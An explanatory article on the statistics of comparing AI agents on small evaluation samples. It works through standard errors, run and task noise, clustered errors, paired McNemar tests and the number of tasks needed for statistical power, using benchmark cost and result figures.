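# Statistical power and error bars when comparing many AI agents on small evaluation samples

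## Judging agents by sampled outcomes

When people can't tell from an AI agent's internals how good it is, they usually count how many of a set of tasks it passes or, in other settings, how many games it wins or votes it receives. Any such count depends partly on which tasks were chosen and partly on luck in each attempt, so two equally good agents will often get different scores, and the better of two agents will sometimes get the lower one. Statistical methods can estimate how large these chance effects are likely to be. The effects matter most when there are many agents, few tasks and small differences between the agents.

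Suppose an evaluator must choose among ten agents that fix software bugs. She has 50 tasks, each a bug report with a hidden set of automated tests, and she sees only whether an agent passes or fails each task. Agent A passes 35 tasks (70%), Agent B passes 33 (66%), and the other eight pass fewer.

An *agent* here is the whole system under test, which consists of a language model and the program that runs it (the scaffold). The scaffold passes the model the results of its tools and decides when it stops. In other fields the agent may be a trained policy that plays a game. One model in two scaffolds counts as two agents, as it does in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), a study of how to pick tasks from public agent benchmarks. A *task* is one item of the evaluation, a *run* is one attempt by one agent at one task, and a *score* is an agent's average outcome over the tasks. The evaluator therefore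 has 500 runs and ten scores.

### What 35 passes out of 50 establish

Suppose A would pass a fixed share p of all bug reports of this kind, and the 50 tasks are a random sample of them. The typical distance between the score and p is the *standard error*, which is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n pass-or-fail tasks. The evaluator does not know p, so she uses the observed 0.70 and gets √(0.7 × 0.3/50) = 0.065, or 6.5 percentage points.

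Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains this kind of calculation for researchers who test language models. Anthropic's summary of that paper, *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), gives the usual formula for a 95% *confidence interval*, which is the observed pass rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. For A, that is 12.7 points either way, or from about 57% to about 83%. If the evaluator repeatedly drew fresh samples of 50 tasks and computed an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain A's true pass rate. B's 66% is well inside A's interval.

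An agent that scores 75% on 500 tasks has a standard error of 1.9 points and a 95% confidence interval of 3.8 points either way. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so ten times as many tasks would cut it to about a third. This calculation assumes that the tasks are independent and that each agent attempts each task once. Clustered tasks and repeated runs need a different formula.

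To compare A with B directly, the evaluator starts from a *null hypothesis*, here that the two are equally good at bugs of this kind. Tasks that both agents pass, or both fail, do not help her to tell them apart. What remains are the discordant tasks, which one agent passes and the other fails. Say there are ten, of which A alone passes six and B alone passes four. Under the null hypothesis each of them is a fair coin toss, and ten fair coins split six to four or more unevenly, in one direction or the other, about 75% of the time. That figure is the *p-value*: the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed. (It is not the probability that the agents are equal, though people often read it so.)

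A's 35 passes against B's 33 are not good evidence that A is better, however the passes are distributed across tasks. At best for A, it passed every task B passed and two more. Even then p would be 0.5, because if the agents were equally good, two tasks that only one of them passed would both favour the same agent half the time.

Evaluators commonly declare a difference real when p falls below 0.05. If two agents are equally good, declaring a difference between them is a *false positive*, and this threshold limits its probability to at most 5%. Missing a real difference is a *false negative*. *Statistical power* is the probability of detecting a difference of a given size when it exists, or one minus the probability of a false negative.

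The evaluation has very low statistical power. Suppose that A really is 4 points better and that the agents again disagree on ten tasks, each of which A wins with probability 0.6. The p-value falls below 0.05 only if one agent wins at least nine of the ten. A does so about 5% of the time, so about 19 in 20 such evaluations would miss the difference. A result of "no significant difference" on 50 tasks is therefore weak evidence that two agents are equally good.

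### Why the samples stay small

The obvious remedy is more tasks, but the ten public benchmarks in *Evaluating More with Less* have 45 to 607 each, while question-and-answer tests for language models often have thousands of items. The ten benchmarks have published results for 12 to 101 agents. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, attributes the difference in size to the resources each item requires, since an agent task takes a whole working session with tools rather than one prompt and one response.

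In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents up to three hours for each of 77 command-line tasks. On average, a task took 262 model calls and 94 minutes of waiting for the model, and cost $48.41. One pass through all 77 tasks cost about $285 with the cheapest of 15 models and about $30,581 with the most expensive, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. These estimates use list prices and exclude any discounts providers may give for repeated text, so actual bills could be lower. Unsolved tasks cost more than solved ones, because a stuck agent keeps working and each further step sends a longer history back to the model. Astra averaged $664 per unsolved task and $101 per solved one.

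Other recent cost estimates vary widely but support the same conclusion. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a mean cost of $3.9 to $89.9 per long research task, depending on the model. According to *EarlyEval* (2026), one pass over SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, costs several hundred dollars, and one pass over a related benchmark with images can exceed $2,200. The table compares the cost of some evaluations with their precision. Its last numerical column is the binomial standard error for an agent that passes half the tasks.

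| Benchmark | Tasks | Median cost of one pass | Highest cost of one pass | Standard error at 50% | Costs from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | $22 | $180 | 7.1 points | Ndzomga |
| SWE-bench Verified, 50-task subset (software issues) | 50 | $163 | $1,600 | 7.1 points | Ndzomga |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | $140 | $2,829 | 3.9 points | Ndzomga |
| Online Mind2Web (web navigation) | 300 | $276 | $1,610 | 2.9 points | Ndzomga |
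| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 77 | about $1,450 | $30,581 | 5.7 points | Li and colleagues |

Grading can add to the cost of an evaluation. Automated tests check a bug fix for almost nothing, but many kinds of work need a judge. In PaperBench, for example, agents try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that grading costs $66 a paper with a cheap model as judge and would cost about $830 with a stronger one. Sometimes the judge must be a human expert. *FLYAOC* (Zhang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) scored agents on how many known facts about fruit-fly genes they could recover from the literature. Agents may also find correct facts that the reference database lacks, but the paper leaves measuring these to future work because it requires human validation.

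Evaluators on a budget give up precision. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs covering nine models and nine benchmarks. They tested agents on software issues with a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, the same size as the evaluator's sample. In most evaluations they ran each agent only once, because repeating the runs to get confidence intervals was too expensive. Hugging Face estimates that running everything eight times would have cost roughly $320,000.

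Testing ten agents on that 50-task subset would cost the evaluator $1,630 at the median price and $16,000 at the highest. Testing them on 500 tasks would cost ten times as much.

### Is A better, what is the order, which is best

She could be asking any of three things, and the same 500 runs may answer one of them and not another.

Deciding whether A is better than B depends on the difference between their scores, the standard error of that difference, and usually a margin. Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, asks the evaluator to set this margin in advance as the smallest improvement that would justify preferring one agent. Any lead counts if the margin is zero, but with a margin of 5 points, A's 4-point lead would not be enough even if the evaluator knew it exactly. Huang also separates this decision from estimating a score, since part of a benchmark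 can predict an agent's final score fairly accurately and still lead to the wrong choice between two agents with similar scores.

Ranking ten agents involves 45 pairwise comparisons. If all ten were equally good and each test had the full 5% chance of a false positive, the evaluator should expect about two false positives, so a threshold that suits one comparison is too lax for all 45. She also needs to summarize how far the ranking can be trusted. Ndzomga uses Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones. If there are no ties, (τ + 1)/2 is the probability that two rankings put a randomly chosen pair of agents in the same order. A tau of 0.80 therefore means agreement on 90% of pairs, which with ten agents still leaves four or five pairs in the wrong order. A and B may well be one of them, because close pairs are the easiest to get wrong.

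A buyer who wants only the best agent doesn't need runs that separate the ninth agent from the tenth. But the highest of ten noisy scores tends to overstate the quality of the agent that got it, a bias called the winner's curse. Mistakes between nearly equal agents do little harm, since choosing an agent one point worse than the best loses only one point. Kapoor and colleagues found that on ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 data-analysis tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 30% and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. The standard error of each score is about 4.5 points. A buyer could reasonably choose o4-mini without settling which is better.

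### These 50 tasks, or all tasks like them

A passed more of these 50 tasks than B, and that result needs no error bar. An error bar is needed to claim that A would also fix more future bugs, because that claim generalizes from the 50 tasks to a wider population. Anthropic argues in its post that people want this broader claim from an evaluation, and it treats the questions as drawn from an unseen "question universe". The confidence interval computed above is for performance across that universe.

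Huang instead takes the completed task list as fixed and asks how soon a partial run would reach the same conclusion as the full one. He says that claims about future tasks need a different model. Suppose the evaluator's 50 tasks are the first tenth of a 500-task benchmark. Running all 500 removes the uncertainty from the choice of tasks if she wants a result for that benchmark alone, but it still leaves an interval of nearly 4 points either way if she wants to predict results on future bugs.

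Both choices are coherent, but the second seems more natural for someone buying an agent. It assumes that the tasks were drawn at random, which is rarely quite true because benchmark builders usually take the tasks they can find and check. If all 50 bug reports come from one code repository where A happens to do well, A's interval will be centred too high, and nothing in the formula's result will show the error.

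Even on a fixed list, the outcome can change from one run to the next. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a review of research on this instability, attributes it partly to random sampling of the model's output, hardware that does not compute identically each time, and randomness in the agent's environment. Reports should therefore state which variation an error bar covers. For example, Zhang and colleagues report that on their 100 genes GPT-5 averaged 57.3% ± 5.8 points, and the much cheaper GPT-5-mini averaged 56.5% ± 3.4 points. They obtained these ranges by resampling the genes, and they warn readers not to interpret them as the spread across repeated runs.

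### Reversed and unresolved rankings

If the evaluator repeats her test on 50 new tasks and B comes out ahead, the ranking has *reversed*. If her data do not establish which agent is better, the ranking is *unresolved*. A reversal requires two results, but a single result, such as 35 passes against 33, can be unresolved. Huang uses "unresolved" more narrowly, for a partial run that cannot yet support a conclusion about the full benchmark.

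It is easy to confuse an unresolved ranking, where the error bars are too wide to show which agent is better, with one that reverses when the test is repeated. Two equally good agents will swap places in about half of all repeats, ignoring ties, and if the results were all unresolved, these swaps are expected. An unresolved order may also hold up in every repeat if the leading agent really is slightly better. A reversal between two well-resolved rankings, however, is a reason to look for something that changed between the tests.

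The results of Li and colleagues contain examples of each. GPT-6 Astra came first with 37 of the 77 tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol came second with 32. Astra led by 24 to 18 on the 30 tasks that asked agents to rebuild a program from examples of its behaviour. Sol led by 14 to 13 on the other 47, but a one-task lead is too small to show that Sol is better at those tasks. Astra's overall lead of five is also too small to show that it would do better on other tasks of this kind. The subtotals imply that Astra passed at least six tasks that Sol failed, and that Sol passed at least one that Astra failed. A split of six to one has a p-value of 0.125, and the p-value would be higher if the agents' results differed on more tasks with the same overall lead.

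Astra's lead over third-placed Kimi K3, 37 tasks to 17, is statistically significant. Even if the two agents had passed entirely different tasks, the p-value would be about 0.01.

Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 ranked fourth with three hours per task but would have ranked ninth with one hour, because half of the tasks it solved took it more than about two hours. Testing on more tasks would not remove this difference in rank, since rankings under the two time limits measure different things.

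## The error bar on one agent's score

Agent A passed 35 of 50 tasks, so its score of 70% has a standard error of 6.5 points by the formula √(p(1 − p)/n). To derive the formula, suppose n outcomes are independent and each has variance V. Their sum has variance nV. Their average is the sum divided by n, so it has variance nV/n², or V/n, and its standard error is √(V/n). An outcome that is 1 for a pass, with probability p, and 0 for a failure has variance V = p(1 − p), which is 0.21 for a pass rate of 70%.

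If an agent can earn partial credit on a task, p(1 − p) no longer applies. Miller recommends estimating V as the variance of the n observed task scores, which works for any kind of score.

### Task noise and run noise

Some bugs are harder for A than others, so suppose each task has its own pass probability. A different sample of 50 bugs would have been a little easier or harder, and the variance of the pass probabilities across tasks measures this *task noise*. A may also pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. On a task with pass probability q, the variance from this kind of luck is q(1 − q), and its average over all tasks measures the *run noise*. The two variances add up to the total. If the evaluator runs each task K times and averages the results, she divides the run noise by K but leaves the task noise as it was. For n tasks, then:

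SE² = (variance between tasks + variance within tasks / K) / n

Suppose A has a 90% chance of passing on half of all bugs of this kind and a 50% chance on the other half. Its true pass rate is 70%, and each task's pass rate is 20 points away from that, so the variance between tasks is 0.2² = 0.04. The variance within a task is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for the easy half and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the hard half, which averages 0.17. The total is 0.21, as before. On 50 tasks, the standard error is 6.5 points with one run per task and 3.8 points with five. It never falls below 2.8 points, however many times she runs each task.

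The table compares A with two extreme agents that have the same true pass rate.

| Agent with a 70% pass rate, tested on 50 tasks | Variance between tasks | Variance within tasks | SE, one run | SE, five runs | SE, unlimited runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always passes 70% of tasks and always fails the rest | 0.21 | 0 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Passes half of tasks 90% of the time, half 50% of the time | 0.04 | 0.17 | 6.5 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
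| Passes every task 70% of the time | 0 | 0.21 | 6.5 | 2.9 | 0 |

With one run per task, all three agents have the same standard error, so the simple formula is right for all of them. But she can't tell from one run per task which of the three agents she has, so she can't tell whether more runs would help.

To compute the error bar from repeated runs, she averages the K results on each task, then divides the standard deviation of the 50 averages by √50. She doesn't need to separate the two kinds of noise, because the averages already include the remaining run noise. To separate them, she needs at least two runs per task. She computes p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1) for each task, where p is the task's observed pass rate, and the mean of these values estimates the variance within tasks. She then divides this mean by K and subtracts the result from the variance of the task averages to estimate the variance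 between tasks.

Skipping the subtraction counts leftover run noise as task noise, and adding tasks won't correct the error. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, checked this on the differences between two models on MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems. With five runs per problem, the uncorrected estimate still had a relative error of about 70% when he resampled the problems to create a sample of 2,000.

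Miller advises against removing run noise by lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. In his example, a model answers true-or-false questions, and its chance of being right varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance is 1/12 between questions and 1/6 within them. At temperature zero the model always gives its likelier answer, so it is always right on half the questions and always wrong on the other half. The variance within questions disappears, but the variance between them triples to 1/4, so the total stays the same. More runs could have reduced the original run noise, but they can't reduce the task noise that replaced it. Wang found a similar shift on CRUXEval, a set of questions about what short programs do. When he compared pairs of models, run noise was larger than task noise at a temperature of 0.8 and smaller at 0.2, with about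 the same total.

### Why 50 tasks run five times are not 250 outcomes

Five runs of each task give the evaluator 250 passes and failures, but these outcomes are not independent, because if a bug is easy for A, all five attempts at it are likely to pass. The simple formula requires independent outcomes, so using it with n = 250 gives 2.9 points, when the correct figure is 3.8. The gap grows with the number of runs. With 20 runs per task, the simple formula gives 1.4 points, when the correct figure is 3.1.

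Miller warns against pooling the runs in this way, but the mistake is easy to make. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give the pooled formula in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* when they explain confidence intervals, and the correct split a few pages later when they discuss how to allocate a budget.

Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the effect of pooling on real data. They ran 16 language models five times on each of 99 recent programming problems. For GPT-4.1, the pooled 95% interval was 8.6 points wide, compared with 18.2 points for an interval that treats the problems as a sample. Across the models, pooling made the intervals about half as wide as they should have been for predicting performance on new problems. In simulations built to resemble three of the models, pooled 95% intervals contained the true score only 60% to 72%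 of the time.

These were single-prompt tests without tools, but a smaller study of agents suggests the same thing. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) reports on 15 tasks with five runs each. It computes its intervals by repeatedly drawing 15 tasks at random with replacement, keeping all five runs of each drawn task together. It does not use intervals that count every run separately, which are typically about 1.5 times narrower.

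### More tasks or more runs

Suppose the evaluator can run A only 250 times but has plenty of unused bug reports. If she tries 250 different bugs once each, the standard error is 2.9 points. It rises to 3.8 points if she tries 50 bugs five times each, and to 6.8 if she tries ten bugs 25 times each. Run noise contributes the same amount in all three cases, because it depends only on the total number of runs. Task noise shrinks as the number of tasks grows, so when the number of runs is fixed and tasks are plentiful, one run per task always gives the smallest standard error.

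Repeating tasks instead of adding new ones can increase the error by more than it does for A. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, an agent's variance between tasks is five times its variance within them. With 400 runs in total, 100 tasks run four times each give a standard error 68% lower than ten tasks run 40 times each. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) compares ways to allocate runs on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times the error of a plan that added questions first and varied the prompt's wording only when no questions were left.

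More runs per task make sense when there are no new tasks to add or new ones are expensive. On a finished benchmark of 50 tasks, repeating them is the only way left to narrow the error bar. Miller advises stopping once the variance within tasks divided by K is small compared with the variance between tasks. For A, going from five runs per task to ten would take another 250 runs and reduce the standard error from 3.8 to 3.4 points. Using those runs on 50 new tasks, five runs each, would reduce it to 2.7, lower than any number of runs on the original 50 could.

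If new tasks cost money to write and check, Zhou and colleagues give the number of runs per task that buys the most precision:

best K = √((variance within tasks / variance between tasks) × (cost of a new task / cost of a run))

Running an agent once on one task from the 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified costs about $3 at the median price. If a new bug report with reliable tests costs $30, the best K for A is six or seven runs per task. But the evaluator has ten agents to test, and she can use the new bug report for all of them. Repeating a task once with every agent costs about $30, so the best K falls to about two, provided the other agents have a similar mix of noise. The more agents she tests, the better it is to spend money on new tasks rather than repeat runs.

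How much repeated runs help depends on how much the agent's results vary from run to run. For the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, run noise was typically about a third of task noise, and even unlimited runs would have narrowed the median model's interval by only 14%. They still recommend a pilot of two or three runs per task, because run noise can't be estimated from a single run. That seems to me a good default for agents too, though their figures come from one benchmark at one temperature.

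### Tasks that share a source

So far the tasks have been independent of one another. Bug reports often aren't, since several may come from the same code repository, and an agent that can't get a project's tests to run will probably fail most of its bugs. Miller's *clustered standard error* allows for this dependence:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ_c Σ_i Σ_(j≠i) (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)

The first term, SE², is the squared standard error she would get by assuming independence. In the second term, s_ic is the score on task i in cluster c, and s̄ is the agent's average score over all tasks. Each product multiplies two different tasks' deviations from s̄, where both tasks are in the same cluster. It is positive if the two scores are on the same side of the average and negative if they are on opposite sides. The three sums add the products over every ordered pair of tasks within each cluster,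 and 1/n² puts the total on the scale of a squared standard error. If tasks in a cluster have nothing in common, the products roughly cancel.

In an extreme case, the 50 bugs come from ten repositories with five bugs each, and A passes everything in seven repositories and nothing in the other three. A pass is 0.3 above A's average, and a failure is 0.7 below it. Five tasks form 20 ordered pairs, so each repository of passes contributes 20 × 0.09 = 1.8 and each repository of failures contributes 20 × 0.49 = 9.8. The total across all ten repositories is 42, and dividing by 50² gives 0.0168. Adding the original 0.0042 gives 0.021, and the square root is a standard error of 14.5 points. Ten independent tasks would give the same standard error, because the five results within each repository are identical and provide only one piece of information.

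Real clusters fall between this case and independence. Miller computed both standard errors for Anthropic models on three question sets. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the simple one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths questions, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on RACE-H, which has 3,498 questions about 1,045 passages.

Before any results exist, the evaluator can estimate the loss with the *design effect*, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance. For clusters of m tasks each it is

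design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where ρ is the *intraclass correlation*, the correlation between the scores of two tasks from the same cluster. Suppose she has 100 tasks from 20 repositories, five from each, and ρ is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so her 100 tasks are worth 100/2.2, or about 45 independent ones. At a pass rate of 70% the standard error is 6.8 points, slightly worse than for 50 independent tasks.

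The value of 0.3 is an assumption, but it is close to the correlation of about 0.28 that Miller's ratio for MGSM implies among the ten versions of a question. The correlation within a repository could well be different, so an evaluator who has earlier agents' results on the same tasks should estimate ρ from those results.

If she doubles her sample by taking five more bugs from each of the same 20 repositories, her 200 tasks give only as much precision as 54 independent ones. Taking the extra bugs from 20 new repositories would raise that to 91. However many tasks she takes from the original 20 repositories, they can't give more precision than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent tasks.

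The same formula shows why pooling repeated runs makes the error bar too small. The runs on one task form a cluster, and Zhou and colleagues apply the formula to them in this way. A's runs on the same task have a correlation of 0.04/0.21 = 0.19, so five runs per task have a design effect of 1.76. Its square root, 1.33, is the ratio of the correct 3.8 points to the pooled 2.9. To account for both repeated runs and repositories, she can average the runs on each task and then cluster the averages by repository.

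### Choosing the cluster

The choice of cluster depends on what would change if someone repeated the evaluation with a new sample. If the sample would bring new repositories, each with several bugs, the repository is the cluster. Similarly, the document is the cluster if the sample would bring new documents, each with several questions.

In customer-service evaluations, a second language model often plays the customer. If it plays several characters who each appear in many tasks, an uncooperative character can lower the agent's score on all of its tasks, so the standard error should be clustered by character. If every customer is the same model with the same instructions, there is only one cluster, and the evaluator would have to test with a second simulated user to estimate how the score would change.

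Seeds, the numbers that start a program's random choices, can also create clusters. Suppose a laboratory trains a game-playing policy five times from different seeds and plays 100 games with each result. If the claim is about the training method, the five seeds are the clusters. The sample for a claim about one finished policy is its 100 games, and any games that share a seed that generates the same map form a cluster.

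Sometimes two groupings are both reasonable. Miller clusters MGSM by question because the ten versions of each question are translations of one another, not independent draws. *Beyond statistical significance* (2025), a study of multilingual evaluation, separates variation between languages from variation within them. Its approach suits someone who wants to know how a model would do in languages outside the test. For that purpose, MGSM's sample size is ten languages, regardless of how many questions it contains.

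When it is unclear which unit to cluster by, the larger one is usually safer. If the tasks within it turn out to be unrelated, the clustered standard error will on average be close to the simple one. But larger units give fewer clusters, and with only a handful, the estimated standard error is unreliable.

Whole benchmarks can act as clusters too. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed about 30,000 runs from nine agent benchmarks. They measured reliability as the share of variance in scores that reflects lasting differences between models. For rankings meant to hold across many kinds of agent work, they project a reliability of about 0.44 if all the tasks come from one benchmark and 0.75 if the same number are spread over nine. They also found that for ranking models regardless of scaffold, even unlimited tasks would raise reliability by at most about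 0.10, because most models had been tried in only a few scaffolds.

### When the task list is fixed

All these error bars apply to a wider population of tasks. If the evaluator cares only about these 50 bugs, task noise and any clustering in difficulty don't matter. Only run noise remains, so the standard error is √(variance within tasks / (nK)). For A, this is 5.8 points with one run per task and 2.6 points with five.

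*New Report*, a 2026 announcement by the US standards agency NIST, calls performance on the fixed list *benchmark accuracy* and performance on the wider population *generalized accuracy*. The usual standard error, computed from the spread of scores across tasks, suits generalized accuracy but is too large for benchmark accuracy. Even pooled intervals can be too wide for a fixed list. GPT-4.1's pooled interval was 8.6 points, which was far too narrow for new problems but about twice the correct 4.1 points for the 99 problems themselves.

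Wang compares the fixed reading to a driving theory test whose questions are published in advance, so a learner only has to answer those questions. The fixed reading also suits a company with a particular backlog of bugs to clear.

But the evaluator can't compute the narrower bar from one run per task. A's 35 passes fit an agent that would pass the same 35 tasks every time, which has no run noise, and they also fit an agent that passes each task 70% of the time, for which the standard error is 6.5 points. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, suggest repeating only some of the tasks. They want to estimate the average score over 4,400 planned runs, five on each of 880 programming tasks, without doing all of them. They run every task once, run a random 220 of them a second time, and count how often the two runs disagree. If they rarely disagree, the missing runs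 are unlikely to change the score much. On recorded results, the method's intervals were narrower on average than those from 1,100 runs drawn at random in 15 of 16 model configurations, and the median reduction in width was 30.6%.

Extra runs needn't be spread evenly either. *Speculative Evaluation of Stochastic LLMs* (2026) uses a few pilot runs to find the tasks where results vary most from run to run, and gives those more of the remaining budget. The classical rule, Neyman allocation, gives each task runs in proportion to the standard deviation of its results. For A, this would mean about five runs of each hard task for every three of each easy one, and would reduce the standard error only from 2.6 to 2.5 points. The gain is larger when an agent always gets the same result on most tasks and varies on the rest.

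An evaluator can also treat the repositories as fixed and only the bugs as a random sample. Suppose a company will use the agent only on future bugs in the 20 repositories that its 100-task sample covers. Differences between repositories then add no sampling error, provided each repository's share of the sample matches its share of future bugs. With a within-repository correlation of 0.3, the standard error falls from 6.8 points to 3.8, and the company can reduce it further by testing more bugs from the same repositories.

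## How many outcomes it takes to tell two agents apart

To choose between two agents, the evaluator needs an error bar on the difference between their scores, which she can't read directly from their separate error bars. Two 95% intervals can overlap even when the difference is significant, though people often take overlap to mean that it isn't. A's interval runs from 57% to 83% and B's from 53% to 79%, and in this case the difference is not significant.

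Suppose A and B had attempted different random samples of tasks, and both scores had the same standard error, s. The variances of independent scores add, so the difference has a standard error of √(s² + s²), or 1.41s. A gap is significant at the 5% level if it exceeds 1.96 times this, or 2.77s. But each 95% confidence interval extends 1.96s from its own score, so the two overlap until the gap exceeds 3.92s. Any gap between 2.77s and 3.92s is therefore significant even though the intervals overlap. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, a guide to common misreadings, gives the example of intervals from 1.04 to 4.96 and from 4.16 to 19.84, which overlap even though the p-value for the difference is 0.03.

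Overlap between intervals is even less informative when the agents attempt the same tasks. Suppose A passes 35 of 50 tasks, and another agent, C, passes only 29 of those 35. C's 58% is inside A's interval, and A's 70% is inside C's. With independent samples, that would rule out a significant difference. But A passed all six tasks on which their results differ. If each agent were equally likely to be the one that passed each of those tasks, one of them would pass all six only about 3% of the time.

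### The variance of a paired difference

On each shared task, the evaluator can subtract B's outcome from A's. The result is 1 if only A passes, −1 if only B passes, and 0 if they agree. The average of the 50 results is the gap between the two scores, so the standard error of the gap is the standard deviation of these results divided by √50. This is a *paired comparison*, and the variance on a single task is

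Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

The covariance, Cov(A, B), measures how much the two outcomes rise and fall together from task to task. It equals their correlation, ρ, times the two standard deviations. If both agents have variance V, the right-hand side becomes 2V(1 − ρ).

Bugs that are hard for one agent tend to be hard for another, so ρ is usually positive. Anthropic puts the correlation between frontier models at 0.3 to 0.7 on popular question sets, which means that pairing removes roughly 30% to 70% of the variance without a single extra run. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, measured the saving on 40 pairs of language models. An unpaired calculation asked for more questions than a paired one in every case, and the median ratio was 2.15. (Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's own sample-size formula is paired.)

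If A and B disagree on ten tasks, the correlation between their results is 0.54. The paired standard error is then 6.3 points, compared with 9.3 for independent samples, and the 95% interval for A's lead runs from about −8 to +16 points. Calculating the paired error requires knowing which tasks each agent passed, which is a good reason to publish results task by task and not only as totals.

### Discordant tasks and McNemar's test

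The 50 tasks divide as follows.

| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 29 | 6 | 35 |
| A fails | 4 | 11 | 15 |
| Total | 33 | 17 | 50 |

The 29 tasks that both agents pass and the 11 that both fail contribute nothing to A's two-task lead. The lead comes entirely from the ten discordant tasks, of which A passes six and B passes four. If the evaluator added 100 easy tasks that both agents pass, A would still lead by two tasks, and the evidence that A is better would be no stronger. The lead would shrink from 4 percentage points to 1.3, but the standard error would shrink by about the same factor.

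McNemar's exact test treats the discordant tasks as fair coin tosses, as the evaluator did when she first compared A and B. With m discordant tasks, of which the less successful agent wins k, the two-sided p-value is

p = 2 × [C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, k)] / 2^m

where C(m, j) is the number of ways to choose j tasks out of m. (If the split is even, p is 1.) For six against four this gives 2 × 386/1,024, the same 0.75 as before. With five discordant tasks, even a split of five to nil gives only 0.0625, so the exact test can't find a significant difference unless the agents disagree on at least six tasks.

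A small evaluation can still distinguish two agents if one of them wins nearly all the problems on which their results differ. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) compares two methods on 20 problems. They agree on 11, and of the other nine, one method solves eight and the other solves one. The test gives a p-value of 2 × 10/512, or about 0.04.

The exact test is stricter than it needs to be. The number of wins is a whole number, so the p-value moves in jumps, and the largest possible value below 0.05 may be far below it. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated the false positive rate in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. At a nominal 5% level, the exact test's rate averaged 2.0%. They recommend the *mid-p* version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the two-sided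 p-value. Its rate averaged 3.5% and stayed below 5% in every scenario, though this isn't guaranteed in general. For A and B the mid-p value is 0.55, and a split of five to zero becomes significant, with a mid-p value of 0.03. To detect a 25-point difference with 80% power, the exact test needed 49 pairs on average and the mid-p test needed 43.

### The number of tasks for 80% power

Let σ² be the variance of the difference on one task. On n tasks, the measured gap has a standard error of σ/√n, and it varies around the true gap, δ, roughly along a bell curve. The evaluator declares a difference if the measured gap exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, the measured gap would clear the threshold only half the time. For it to do so 80% of the time, the true gap must be another 0.84 standard errors higher, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84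 standard deviations below its centre. The true gap therefore has to be 2.80 standard errors:

δ = 2.80 × σ/√n, which gives n = 7.85 × σ²/δ²

For two independent samples with pass rates near 75%, σ² is 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.375. When the agents share tasks, σ² depends on the discordance rate, d, which is the share of tasks on which they disagree. The squared difference is 1 on a discordant task and 0 on any other, so its average is d, and the variance is d − δ². Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Have Converged*, found that neighbouring agents near the top of the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard disagreed on a median of 61 of 500 tasks, or about 12%. A and B disagreed on ten of 50, or 20%. Two agents that each pass 75% of tasks, with no tendency to pass the same ones, would disagree on 37.5%.

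| True gap | Independent samples near 75% (tasks per agent) | Shared tasks, 20% discordant | Shared tasks, 12% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7,360 | 3,920 | 2,350 |
| 5 points | 1,180 | 620 | 370 |
| 10 points | 290 | 150 | 86 |

The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many tasks, and a gap a fifth as large takes 25 times as many. The paired columns rise slightly faster because σ² also depends a little on δ. At A and B's discordance rate, the evaluator would need about 970 shared bugs, rather than the 50 she has, for an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 4 points.

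Even all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified are too few to reliably detect a 2-point gap between two agents whose results differ on 12% of tasks. Detecting that gap would take 2,350 bugs, and running both agents on them would cost about $15,000 at $3.26 per run, the median price on the 50-task subset. Detecting a 5-point gap would cost about $2,400.

Kotawala checked the sample-size formula against recorded results for three pairs of models with gaps of 6.3 to 10.1 points. In 1,000 random samples of the prescribed size for each pair, McNemar's test detected the gap 80% to 83% of the time. The normal approximation is less accurate when few tasks are discordant. With 86 tasks, 12% discordance and a 10-point gap, the exact test has about 74% power and the mid-p test about 83%, so an evaluator who plans to use the exact test should allow for more tasks.

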